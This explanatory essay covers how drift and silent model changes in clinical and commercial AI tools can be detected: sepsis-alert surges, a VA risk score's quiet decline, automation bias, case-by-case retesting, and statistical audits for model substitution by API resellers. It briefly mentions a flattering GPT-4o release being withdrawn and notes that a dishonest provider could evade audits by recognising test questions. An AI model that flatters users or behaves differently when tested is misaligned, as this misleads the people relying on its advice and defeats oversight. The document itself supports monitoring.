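Hospitals record what happens to their patients, so they should be better placed than most users of AI to find out that a tool has become less reliable. Two well-documented cases of possible or confirmed drift come from American hospitals. Nurses complained within weeks in one case, while researchers found the change in the other by analysing old records about three years after it began.

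### Too many sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. The Epic Sepsis Model, developed by the medical-records company Epic, scores each patient from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis in the next six hours. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 set off an alert. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had said there were too many.

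The nurses were right about the number of alerts. Wong and colleagues counted them at 24 hospitals, including Michigan's, before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case.

| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Alerts per day as a share of patients | 9% | 21% |

At these rates, a nurse looking after five patients would have gone from about one alert every two days to one a day.

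It is less clear that the alerts had become less accurate. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call them spurious and explain that COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues treat dataset shift as only one possibility, because they did not measure the model's accuracy. (Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI, is an author of both papers.)

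The patients may also really have been sicker. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many fairly healthy people from the wards. But even if none of those people would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients with alerts only from 9% to 14%. The rest of the rise must have come from sicker patients, from the model mistaking COVID-19 for bacterial sepsis, or from both.

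The nurses, then, noticed extra work. In *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Piatek quotes Singh as saying that the number of alerts "felt untenable". If the model had started to miss sepsis cases instead, the nurses would have received fewer alerts and had less reason to complain.

A fall in accuracy with no change in the number of alerts would also be hard to see, because most sepsis alerts are wrong even when the model is working normally. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) describes a model with 14.5% true alerts. If that share halved, a perfect observer who learned whether each alert was true would need about 100 alerts to detect the change. (This and the similar estimates below use Siegmund's approximation and allow the observer one false alarm per 1,000 cases.) A hospital with 40 alerts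 a day, the average in Wong's study before the pandemic, would produce that many in three days, but the nurse with one alert every two days would need about 200 working days.

### A risk score that always flags one patient in ten

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) has an algorithm called Care Assessment Needs that estimates which of more than five million primary-care patients will enter hospital or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues studied a version that the VA trained on 2016 records and introduced in January 2019 (*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, 2025). They calculated its scores for every December from 2016 to 2020 and checked what had happened to the patients by the following March.

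The algorithm ranks patients against each other, and several VA programmes treat the top tenth as high-risk. The table counts those patients as flagged.

| Scores from December | Flagged patients who entered hospital or died | All patients who did | Share of those outcomes among flagged patients | Patients classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 18.3% | 3.8% | 48% | 89.9% |
| 2017 | 18.7% | 3.9% | 48% | 89.9% |
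| 2018 | 18.4% | 3.9% | 47% | 89.8% |
| 2019 | 15.7% | 3.1% | 50% | 90.0% |
| 2020 | 14.3% | 3.0% | 48% | 89.9% |

Between the first and last rows, the share of flagged patients who had the predicted outcome fell by four percentage points. Kolla and colleagues estimate that this change added 18,288 false positives. Overall accuracy stayed the same because the algorithm was right about more of the patients it had not flagged, so anyone who tracked only accuracy would have missed the change.

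The number of patients flagged by the VA's score did not change either, because the score always puts a tenth of patients in the top tenth, however healthy they are. The VA's doctors therefore never saw the rise in alerts that the nurses in Michigan noticed. The sepsis model there had a fixed threshold, so it produced many more alerts when the patients changed.

Most of the decline occurred because fewer patients entered hospital or died. The algorithm flagged about 48% of those who did in both 2016 and 2020. If that share had stayed exactly the same while the outcome became as rare as it did, the first column would have fallen to 14.4%, almost the figure that Kolla and colleagues found. The algorithm was therefore about as good as before at ranking patients, but the patients it flagged were less likely to enter hospital or die. Kolla and colleagues also found large shifts in 19 of the algorithm's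 inputs, such as telehealth visits and hospital stays. Retraining it without those inputs did not reduce the drift.

The study links the decline mainly to the pandemic, but the timing only partly supports this. About two-thirds of the fall from the 2018 level had already appeared in the December 2019 scores. The 90 days that followed those scores ran until late March 2020, when the pandemic had been disrupting American hospitals for only two or three weeks. The study's two shorter comparisons, 2016 with 2018 and 2019 with 2020, don't cover the year with the largest drop.

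The team, which included VA staff, analysed the data between January 2023 and December 2024. They worked from records and did not ask clinicians whether they had noticed anything. The decline lasted at least until March 2021, when the data end.

An individual doctor would have had little chance of noticing. Suppose a doctor has 1,000 patients and the algorithm flags 100 of them. Before the change, about 18 of those 100 would have entered hospital or died within 90 days, compared with about 14 after it. A perfect observer would need the outcomes of about 235 flagged patients to detect this difference, which would take seven months.

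Managers had no obvious warning either. One VA quality measure tracks the share of high-risk patients who receive a palliative care visit, meaning care to relieve the symptoms of serious illness. It was 2.9% in 2018, 2.6% in 2019 and 2.8% in 2020. Over the same period, the share of those visits that went to false positives rose from 61% to 69%. (A false positive may still have needed the visit, and good palliative care may be the reason that some of these patients stayed out of hospital.)

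### Can clinicians recognise a faulty model?

Researchers have also given clinicians deliberately faulty advice to see whether they would resist it. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, each assessed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which could be due to pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they diagnosed patients correctly about 73% of the time.

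Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, report that a reasonably accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. Models that the researchers had trained to be biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or older, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points from the baseline, to about 62%. Clinicians would have stayed at 73% if they had ignored the biased advice.

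About half of the participants also saw an explanation, a coloured map showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. The map raised the benefit of the accurate model to 4.4 points, but did not help people recover from the biased one, even when it highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density. Jabbour says this is because clinicians have to understand what the map means. Someone who sees a bright patch over a bone will recognise the fault only if they realise that the model is using bone density to guess the patient's age.

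With only nine patients, the clinicians had little chance to discover a pattern in the model's errors, so the experiment is stronger evidence about explanations than about experienced users. A doctor who had used one model for a year might notice that it had begun to diagnose pneumonia in every elderly patient, but might also have stopped questioning it by then.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Automation Bias in Mammography* that wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists at every level of experience. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the study did not compare them with radiologists working without AI, so it cannot show how much better the same people would have done alone.

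An eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* helps to explain why AI errors go unnoticed. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A radiologist who has barely looked at a tumour has no independent opinion to compare with the AI's, and will count its miss as a correct answer.

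These experiments test whether clinicians resist bad advice, not whether they notice that a familiar tool has changed. Surveys often test neither ability. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) notes that research on health workers has mostly measured their willingness to use AI, and much less often their ability to judge how well it performs.

### When treatment hides the error

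Clinicians can also remove the evidence of a fault by acting on the advice. If the readmission system flags a patient and extra support then keeps that patient out of hospital, no one can tell whether the prediction was wrong. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, examined how this affects monitoring a system over time.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients the system flags would return to hospital without support, and that support halves the number to 20. The system then gets worse at choosing patients, so that only 20 of every 100 would return without support and 10 return with it. The doctor sees readmissions among flagged patients fall by half, from 20 to 10, and may well conclude that the support programme is improving.

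Flagged patients who receive no support provide clearer evidence, because support hasn't altered their outcomes. A perfect observer would need about 40 of them to detect the fall from 40% to 20%. The number of patients the system must flag before about 40 go without support depends on how much the doctor trusts it.

| Flagged patients who receive support | Flagged patients needed to detect the change |
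|---|---|
| None | About 40 |
| Half | About 80 |
| 95% | About 810 |

The calculation assumes the doctor chooses patients for support at random. A real doctor would probably leave out those who look healthiest, and the monitor could then flag a change in the doctor's habits as a change in the system. Feng and colleagues show that monitoring can still work if it follows the outcomes of untreated patients with the same predicted risk. This works only if the recorded information accounts for doctors' choices, or if any remaining bias in whom they treat stays constant.

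They then simulated three levels of trust. Doctors with no trust ignored the predictions when deciding whom to treat. Doctors with calibrated trust treated patients at a rate matching their predicted risk, so they treated 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30%. Doctors with too much trust treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. They monitored for a change by applying a version of the cumulative-sum test only to untreated patients.

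Greater trust substantially delayed detection when the change mainly affected the patients at highest risk, because the doctors had treated most of the people whose outcomes would have exposed it. When the change affected low-risk and high-risk patients equally, trust made little difference and may have led to slightly earlier detection. Trust therefore hides faults in the cases where the system has the most influence on treatment.

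When doctors notice a problem with an AI system, their response can make it harder for others to detect. They may start to rely more on something the monitor doesn't record, such as how ill a patient looks. The untreated patients are then a different mix from before, which can mask the change in the system. In a simulation Feng and colleagues designed to produce this effect, the test's power to detect the change fell by 30% in the worst case, when doctors changed their behaviour at the same moment as the system got worse. They consider that timing unlikely, but the result still gives doctors a reason to report their suspicions as well as act on them.

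### Late outcomes, scattered among staff

Even when treatment does not obscure the outcome, the person who saw the prediction may never learn what happened to the patient. The VA's doctors had to wait 90 days to find out whether a prediction was right. In the 2026 sepsis evaluation, patients with sepsis typically stayed in hospital for nearly a week, long enough for several shifts of nurses to care for them. A family doctor whose AI tool calls a melanoma harmless may hear nothing for months, and the patient may take the growing mole to another doctor.

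A hospital could combine what all these people know, but someone would have to match each prediction with its outcome. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation, whose models and settings did not change during the study. All four performed differently than they had in testing. Monitoring based on outcomes lagged because staff recorded the outcomes late. Missing or delayed input data was an earlier sign of trouble, but one for the technicians who run the system. A doctor who sees only the final score may not know that half the blood results behind it are missing.

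Kopanitsa also found that calibration often deteriorated before discrimination did. A system is well calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients it rates at 20% risk have the predicted outcome. It discriminates well if it gives higher scores to patients who have the outcome than to those who don't. A doctor might notice poor discrimination when an obviously sick patient gets a low score and a healthy one gets a high score. Poor calibration is harder to see in individual patients, because a patient with a 20% risk and one with a 30% risk can both stay well.

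Recorded outcomes can be misleading too. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues report in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* that when the US government introduced new billing codes for sepsis, recorded cases of sepsis on admission rose 3.8-fold, effectively overnight, while recorded deaths among patients with sepsis fell. A hospital that checked its sepsis model against these records would have seen the model apparently start to miss many cases, even if neither the model nor the patients had changed.

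Some causes of drift are invisible to clinicians. The supplement describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly became less accurate when its data came from a new records system that stored the same measurements slightly differently. Doctors could also cause the problem themselves. Drawing on the skin around a mole with a surgical marker changed a commercial melanoma detector's specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly identified, by up to 40%. A clinic that started marking moles before photographing them would have no obvious reason to connect this habit with a rise in false alarms.

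Finlayson and colleagues note that clinicians are generally responsible for identifying and reporting problems with AI. They advise clinicians to watch for predictions that conflict with their own judgement and for models that seem to behave differently after a software update. Watching for conflicting predictions suits a sudden and obvious failure, such as a score that ignores an abnormal blood test. It would not have helped a VA doctor, because the patients flagged by the tool were still more likely than others to be hospitalised or die.

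### Expecting the tool to improve

Clinicians may also be less watchful because they expect AI tools to improve over time. Jones, Calanzani and colleagues (2025), in *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies*, interviewed 29 people, most of them in Britain, about AI that would help family doctors recognise skin cancer. The group included six family doctors, five patients and five AI researchers. The family doctors and patients assumed that such tools would routinely learn from new data and that regular updates would make them more accurate. The AI researchers were particularly worried that performance would decline.

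The assumption that a tool is constantly improving is wrong for many tools. The VA's algorithm used the same formula throughout the study, and Kopanitsa's four systems did not learn from new patients. Someone who makes this assumption has a reason to trust a tool's advice even when it starts to look odd. Wang and Yin's participants similarly tended to see a larger change as an improvement.

Still, every group Jones and colleagues interviewed wanted to know how anyone would check that the tool was still accurate, and every group suggested ways to do so. Most family doctors did not yet use the technology, so the interviews show what people expected, not how they would behave after a year with the tool.

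Their optimism about updates has some support. Feng and colleagues applied their monitoring method to a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. With a fixed model, the monitor raised an alarm during the pandemic, while a continually retrained model stayed well calibrated. In simulations of a small change, retraining often repaired the model before the monitor had enough evidence to detect a fault.

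But retraining can also introduce errors. In another simulation, the patients did not change, and Feng and colleagues set the monitor to raise a false alarm in 10% of runs. With one type of continually retrained model, the monitor raised an alarm in 19% to 24% of runs, because the updates did not keep the predictions perfectly calibrated. A doctor using such a model would have to cope with changes in its advice that did not reflect any change in the patients.

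Several interviewees feared that family doctors would lose their skill at recognising skin cancers if they relied on AI. This would also make them worse at checking the tool, because doctors whose own opinions are less accurate must compare them with the AI's on more cases to detect a decline in the tool's accuracy.

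## What helps people notice?

The simplest remedy for a quiet change is to announce it. One of Microsoft's design guidelines for AI products, *Notify users about changes*, advises developers to tell users about major model updates so that users can adjust their expectations. Its example is a fitness tracker that used to work badly on stairs and has since improved. The guideline also warns that an update can make a system worse in some areas while improving it overall.

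### Notices and version labels

Update notices help users know when to be suspicious. If one update in ten lowers a diagnostic system's reliability from 90% to 80%, a doctor who has just read about an update should start by assuming a 10% chance that the system has got worse, instead of the 1% in the earlier example. After two errors in a row, she should put the chance at 31% instead of 4%, and after four in a row, at 64% instead of 14%.

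There is little evidence that people use notices this way. Honeycutt's participants reported about as much change whether or not they expected updates. In Mohanty and colleagues' diary study, ten users knew about the new face-recognition model but still disagreed about what it did, and the researchers concluded that simply notifying people is not enough. However, the study had no group without a notice, so it cannot show how much the notice helped. Notices also don't help with dataset shift, because the developer has made no change to announce.

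An update notice may even do harm if people take "updated" to mean "better", as Wang and Yin's participants tended to. Mohanty and colleagues suggest testing this by presenting a worse model as an improvement, but they have not run that test.

Version labels take almost no effort to add and let users say exactly which model gave a bad answer. But users have to trust whoever writes the label. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested eight models on each of three services, and 11 of the 24 combinations failed a check that identifies a model from patterns in its answers.

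Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical exam questions when the researchers bought access from Google, and about 37% through the resellers. A perfect observer with the answer key would need about nine questions to detect a drop that large. (This and the similar estimates below use Siegmund's approximation, with one false alarm per 1,000 cases.) Zhang and colleagues caution that a failed check is evidence of a swap but does not prove one. A service that passes could still switch models later.

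### Comparing the old and new versions

Showing people both versions at work has better evidence. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people train a program that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected moves they disagreed with, and the software chose a new version of the program that fitted their corrections. The researchers told most participants that an update could make the program better or worse.

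Three groups then watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. A fourth group received only a notice, and the software adopted every update for them, so the study cannot show how well people judge an update from a notice alone.

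| | Saw the board they had corrected | Saw the board with the largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected updates that made the program worse across all 18 test boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Accepted updates that improved it on the board they had corrected | 89.8% | 77.7% |

People who saw the familiar board kept 58% of the harmful updates, more than the 50% they would have kept by chance. They judged the one board they saw quite well, but were probably misled because an update can improve play on that board and worsen it on most others.

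The group that saw the largest difference was slightly better than the other group at recognising updates that helped across all the boards. If it had simply been more inclined to reject updates, it would have turned down more of these good ones too. In signal detection terms, the demonstration seems to have improved sensitivity and not just shifted response bias.

Participants did not recognise which demonstration served them better. The groups were about equally satisfied overall, and people who saw the familiar board were more likely to say the demonstration showed them the effect of their corrections. A developer who relied on users' opinions to choose between the two demonstrations might therefore well pick the worse one.

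For a diagnostic tool, a developer could run both versions on stored cases and show doctors the ones where the versions disagree most. In the readmission example, many of these would be elderly patients, which is what the doctor needs to know. However, this method can hide an overall improvement. An update that gains one point on each of 17 boards and loses five on the eighteenth is better on average, but the demonstration would show only the loss. The developer would also have to keep the old version running and be willing to show users where the new one fails.

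### Explaining what changed

A doctor who sees diagnosis y where she used to see x may also want to know why. Most explanation methods describe only the current version. Hatherley proposes "bi-factual" explanations, which would explain why the new version gave this patient y when the old version gave a matching patient x. This might help the many people who, like most of Wang and Yin's participants, never learned how the old model worked.

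This is still a proposal, and Hatherley notes that researchers have done little to develop such explanations. He also warns that, like existing methods, they would only approximate a model's reasoning. In research he cites, existing methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. A plausible explanation of an update could persuade a doctor to accept a worse diagnosis, and reading it would take time during a consultation.

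Hatherley's other proposal is an "update card", a short report that accompanies each new version. It would list changes in performance, training data and known biases, along with any increased tendency to diagnose certain conditions. Developers often neglect to revise the documentation they already publish, and Hatherley doubts that anyone could maintain cards for a system that changes every other day. A card would also describe the model only in general, without explaining why its output for a particular patient has changed.

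How much a card helps would depend on how finely it breaks down the results. If the card for the readmission system showed only that accuracy had risen from 95% to 98%, the doctor would have even less reason to check the system's predictions for elderly patients. If it also showed that the errors now fall on those patients, she would know to start checking those predictions again. Update compatibility, the training method that avoids new errors on cases the old model got right, would leave fewer new errors for the card to report.

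### Recording one's own answer first

Users can also take steps of their own, and the experimental procedure in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) would suit this purpose. Participants make their own decision, then see the AI's prediction and its stated confidence, and can change their minds. Afterwards, they learn whether their final decision and the AI's prediction were each right. The chess players in Chong's experiment learned whether the AI was right only if they had followed its advice.

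A doctor could write down her own diagnosis beside the system's. When she learns the outcome months later, she can check both diagnoses against it, whichever one she acted on. The record also shows which outcomes are most worth looking up.

Suppose, as before, that a doctor is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions and the AI on 90%, with independent errors. They disagree on 30% of cases, and the AI is right in 75% of those disagreements. If the AI's reliability falls to 80%, it is right in only 57% of disagreements. A perfect observer who looked up only the disagreements would need about 44 outcomes to detect the change, compared with 62 for someone who looked up every case. But it would take about 125 patients to produce 44 disagreements, so at 20 patients a week the observer would wait six weeks instead of three.

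Recording an answer before seeing the AI's advice takes time on every case and does not always protect people from bad advice. In the art and dermatology studies that Liu analysed, people did this and still gave up many correct answers when the AI was wrong. Neither study tests the habit itself, because Liu's analysis does not compare these people with others who saw the advice before forming an opinion.

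### Rerunning a fixed set of cases

A more sensitive check is to keep a set of cases with known answers, such as past patients whose diagnoses later tests confirmed, and give them to the system again from time to time. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) developed a statistical test for this kind of comparison in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, to check whether making a model cheaper to run had damaged it.

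The main advice is to compare the system's earlier and later answers case by case. Suppose a doctor saves a system's answers to 100 cases, 90 of which are right. Some months later, the system answers the same cases again and gets only 80 right. The comparison shows that twelve answers have gone from right to wrong and two from wrong to right.

Of the 100 cases, only the 14 whose results changed help the doctor judge whether the system has got worse. If its accuracy had not changed, each of these would be equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Twelve or more would go from right to wrong only 0.6% of the time, so she has good evidence of a real decline. If she compared only the totals, 90 and 80, as though they came from different patients, the figure would be about 2.4%.

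To plan such a check, she needs to know how many cases to collect. Kübler and colleagues give an approximate formula for the chance of detecting a decline:

chance of detection = 1 − Φ(1.64 − δ × √(N / f)),

where δ is the fall in accuracy, N is the number of cases and f is the share of cases that flip in either direction. Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a proportion, and 1.64 is the value that allows a 5% chance of a false alarm. For an 80% chance of detection, the formula gives N ≈ 6.2 × f / δ². The table applies this to a fall from 90% to 80%.

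| Right before, wrong now | Wrong before, right now | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 62 |
| 12% | 2% | 87 |
| 15% | 5% | 124 |
| Different cases each time | | About 155 in each set |

With 87 cases, the doctor could run the check in an afternoon whenever she became suspicious or read about an update. If she ran it every week, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce two or three false alarms a year. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would require about 216 cases.

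She can save effort by dropping cases that are unlikely to flip, as Kübler and colleagues recommend. They cut one large exam-style test by almost half while keeping most of the cases that did flip. A textbook case that every version gets right won't help her detect a change. The remaining cases would give a misleading figure for overall accuracy, but she can still use them to look for a decline.

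Some flips will occur even if nobody has changed the model, because rounding errors can depend on the hardware and on which other requests it is processing, and they occasionally change an answer. The test allows for this by counting flips in both directions, but running the set two or three times at the start would show how many to expect.

The method also cannot detect dataset shift in which only the patients have changed, and it may miss a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic's software was misrouting 0.8% of requests in August 2025, a set of 87 questions would on average have included fewer than one misrouted request. The method also needs questions that have right answers, so it works for diagnoses but not for advice on how a city should divide its budget. For questions like that, a user could still save the old answers and compare them with the new ones.

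### Programs that check whether the model has changed

Researchers have also developed tests that do not require anyone to know the right answers. In the method described in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), an auditor collects answers from the online service and from a trusted copy of the model it claims to use, then tests statistically whether the two sets could plausibly have come from the same source. This requires many answers, so it is expensive to repeat every day.

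*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper way to monitor a service over time. The method looks for prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. With the model's randomness set to its minimum, most prompts produce the same first word every time, but these "border inputs" sometimes produce one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change inside the model can make one of the two words more likely.

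The program finds border inputs by sending random prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. It later sends these prompts again. If a prompt used to give two words equally often, an unchanged model would give the same word ten times in a row only about once in 500 attempts. Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 131 online services and models, and report that it costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable methods.

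Because the method is sensitive, an alarm can show a user that something has changed, but not whether the advice has become worse. If a hospital passed every alarm on to its doctors, they would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

A provider can also answer most requests with the advertised model and only some with a cheaper one. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a test for this. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model and uses it to measure how surprising each word of an answer is. A word's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The score for a whole answer is

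z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

An answer from a different model tends to score high because it contains words that the advertised model would rarely choose. Honest providers use different settings, which can shift all the scores together, so the test first adjusts for any general shift. It then counts how many of 200 answers still score above 3 and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold, which ranges from five to eight depending on the model and the kind of request.

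The test gave false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits for each of 26 ordinary services. The table shows how often the test detected a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with something other than the advertised model, Qwen3.8-27B.

| Model used for 10% of requests | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
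| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The last row is the most worrying because switches between successive releases of one model are so common. Even when the previous release wrote a quarter of the longer answers, the test detected this only 7% of the time.

Mei and colleagues also tried two older methods on short answers, Gao's and one from Zhu, Ye and colleagues' (2025) *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. Neither detected the 10% substitutions with 200 requests. Mei's team had adapted both methods and set them to tolerate the same range of honest settings, so the comparison does not show that the older methods fail at their original tasks.

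An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees, plus a few minutes on a specialised processor. But the auditor needs a copy of the model, which is a bigger obstacle. Outsiders can download Qwen, but not the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many other auditing methods also depend on access or cooperation that commercial services do not offer. A dishonest provider might also evade an audit by recognising test questions and sending them to the right model, as Zhu and colleagues point out.

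Checking a model's identity can also miss the change that matters to a user. One provider in Mei's study added its own instructions to every conversation, and the test flagged that provider in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. These are false alarms for a customer who wants to know whether the provider is selling the advertised model, but altered instructions may matter as much as a new model to someone who takes the model's advice.

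These experiments measured how well programs detect changes, not whether an alarm improves anyone's decisions. The closest evidence on users comes from Karny and colleagues, who tested a conversational display that modestly helped people judge a chatbot's traits.

### Monitoring in hospitals

A hospital that records outcomes can monitor a tool's accuracy directly, for example with the cumulative-sum test. When outcomes arrive late, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, suggest comparing the AI's findings with the radiologist's final report. This works for tools meant to detect the same things the radiologist looks for. If agreement fell only on scans from one machine, the hospital could check whether that machine had a recent software upgrade.

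Automation bias could defeat this kind of monitoring. If a radiologist misses a cancer because the AI reported none, as happened in the eye-tracking study, a computer comparing their answers would count the shared mistake as agreement. To avoid this, a hospital could have some radiologists read a random sample of scans without seeing the AI's answer, though this would take extra work.

Brady and colleagues, writing for five radiology societies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, expect continuous monitoring to be too expensive for most institutions to build themselves. At a minimum, they recommend re-evaluating every AI tool once a year with recent local cases. They also advise hospitals to consider testing again when a manufacturer releases a new version, because an improvement elsewhere may not carry over to local patients.

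With yearly checks, a fault that begins at a random time will last six months on average before the next check. If reliability falls from 90% to 80%, a doctor who uses the system for 20 patients a week will receive about 52 extra wrong recommendations in that time.

More recent guidance from pathologists adds rules for individual updates. In *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) propose that each one should have a recorded version number, someone responsible for approving it, an audit trail and a plan for returning to the old version. Returning to the old version could shorten the harm from a bad update considerably, as it did when OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o. They also want laboratories to decide in advance how bad the results must be before they suspend a tool. They acknowledge that nobody has formally validated their framework. The four requirements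 for an update don't include telling the pathologist who reads the tool's output.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. When Brady and colleagues wrote in January 2024, every AI tool with regulatory approval was fixed, and the FDA had only drafted guidance on "predetermined change control plans". In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

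In December 2024, the FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, which let manufacturers make pre-authorised changes to an AI device without a new submission. These plans give regulators more control over how a tool changes, but they may also make changes more frequent. The guidance recommends that manufacturers update a device's labelling to describe the changes they have made. A doctor may therefore find the update described in the instructions for use but not on the screen where the diagnosis appears.

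The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. Its rules for these systems, which take effect in stages, require a provider to list any pre-planned changes in the instructions it gives to the organisation using the system. If that organisation is a hospital, it then has to tell its doctors about those changes. A substantial change that was not planned in advance requires a new assessment.

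People who consult a general-purpose chatbot about a contract or a rash get less. The Act requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. That duty does not include telling them that a different model is now answering.
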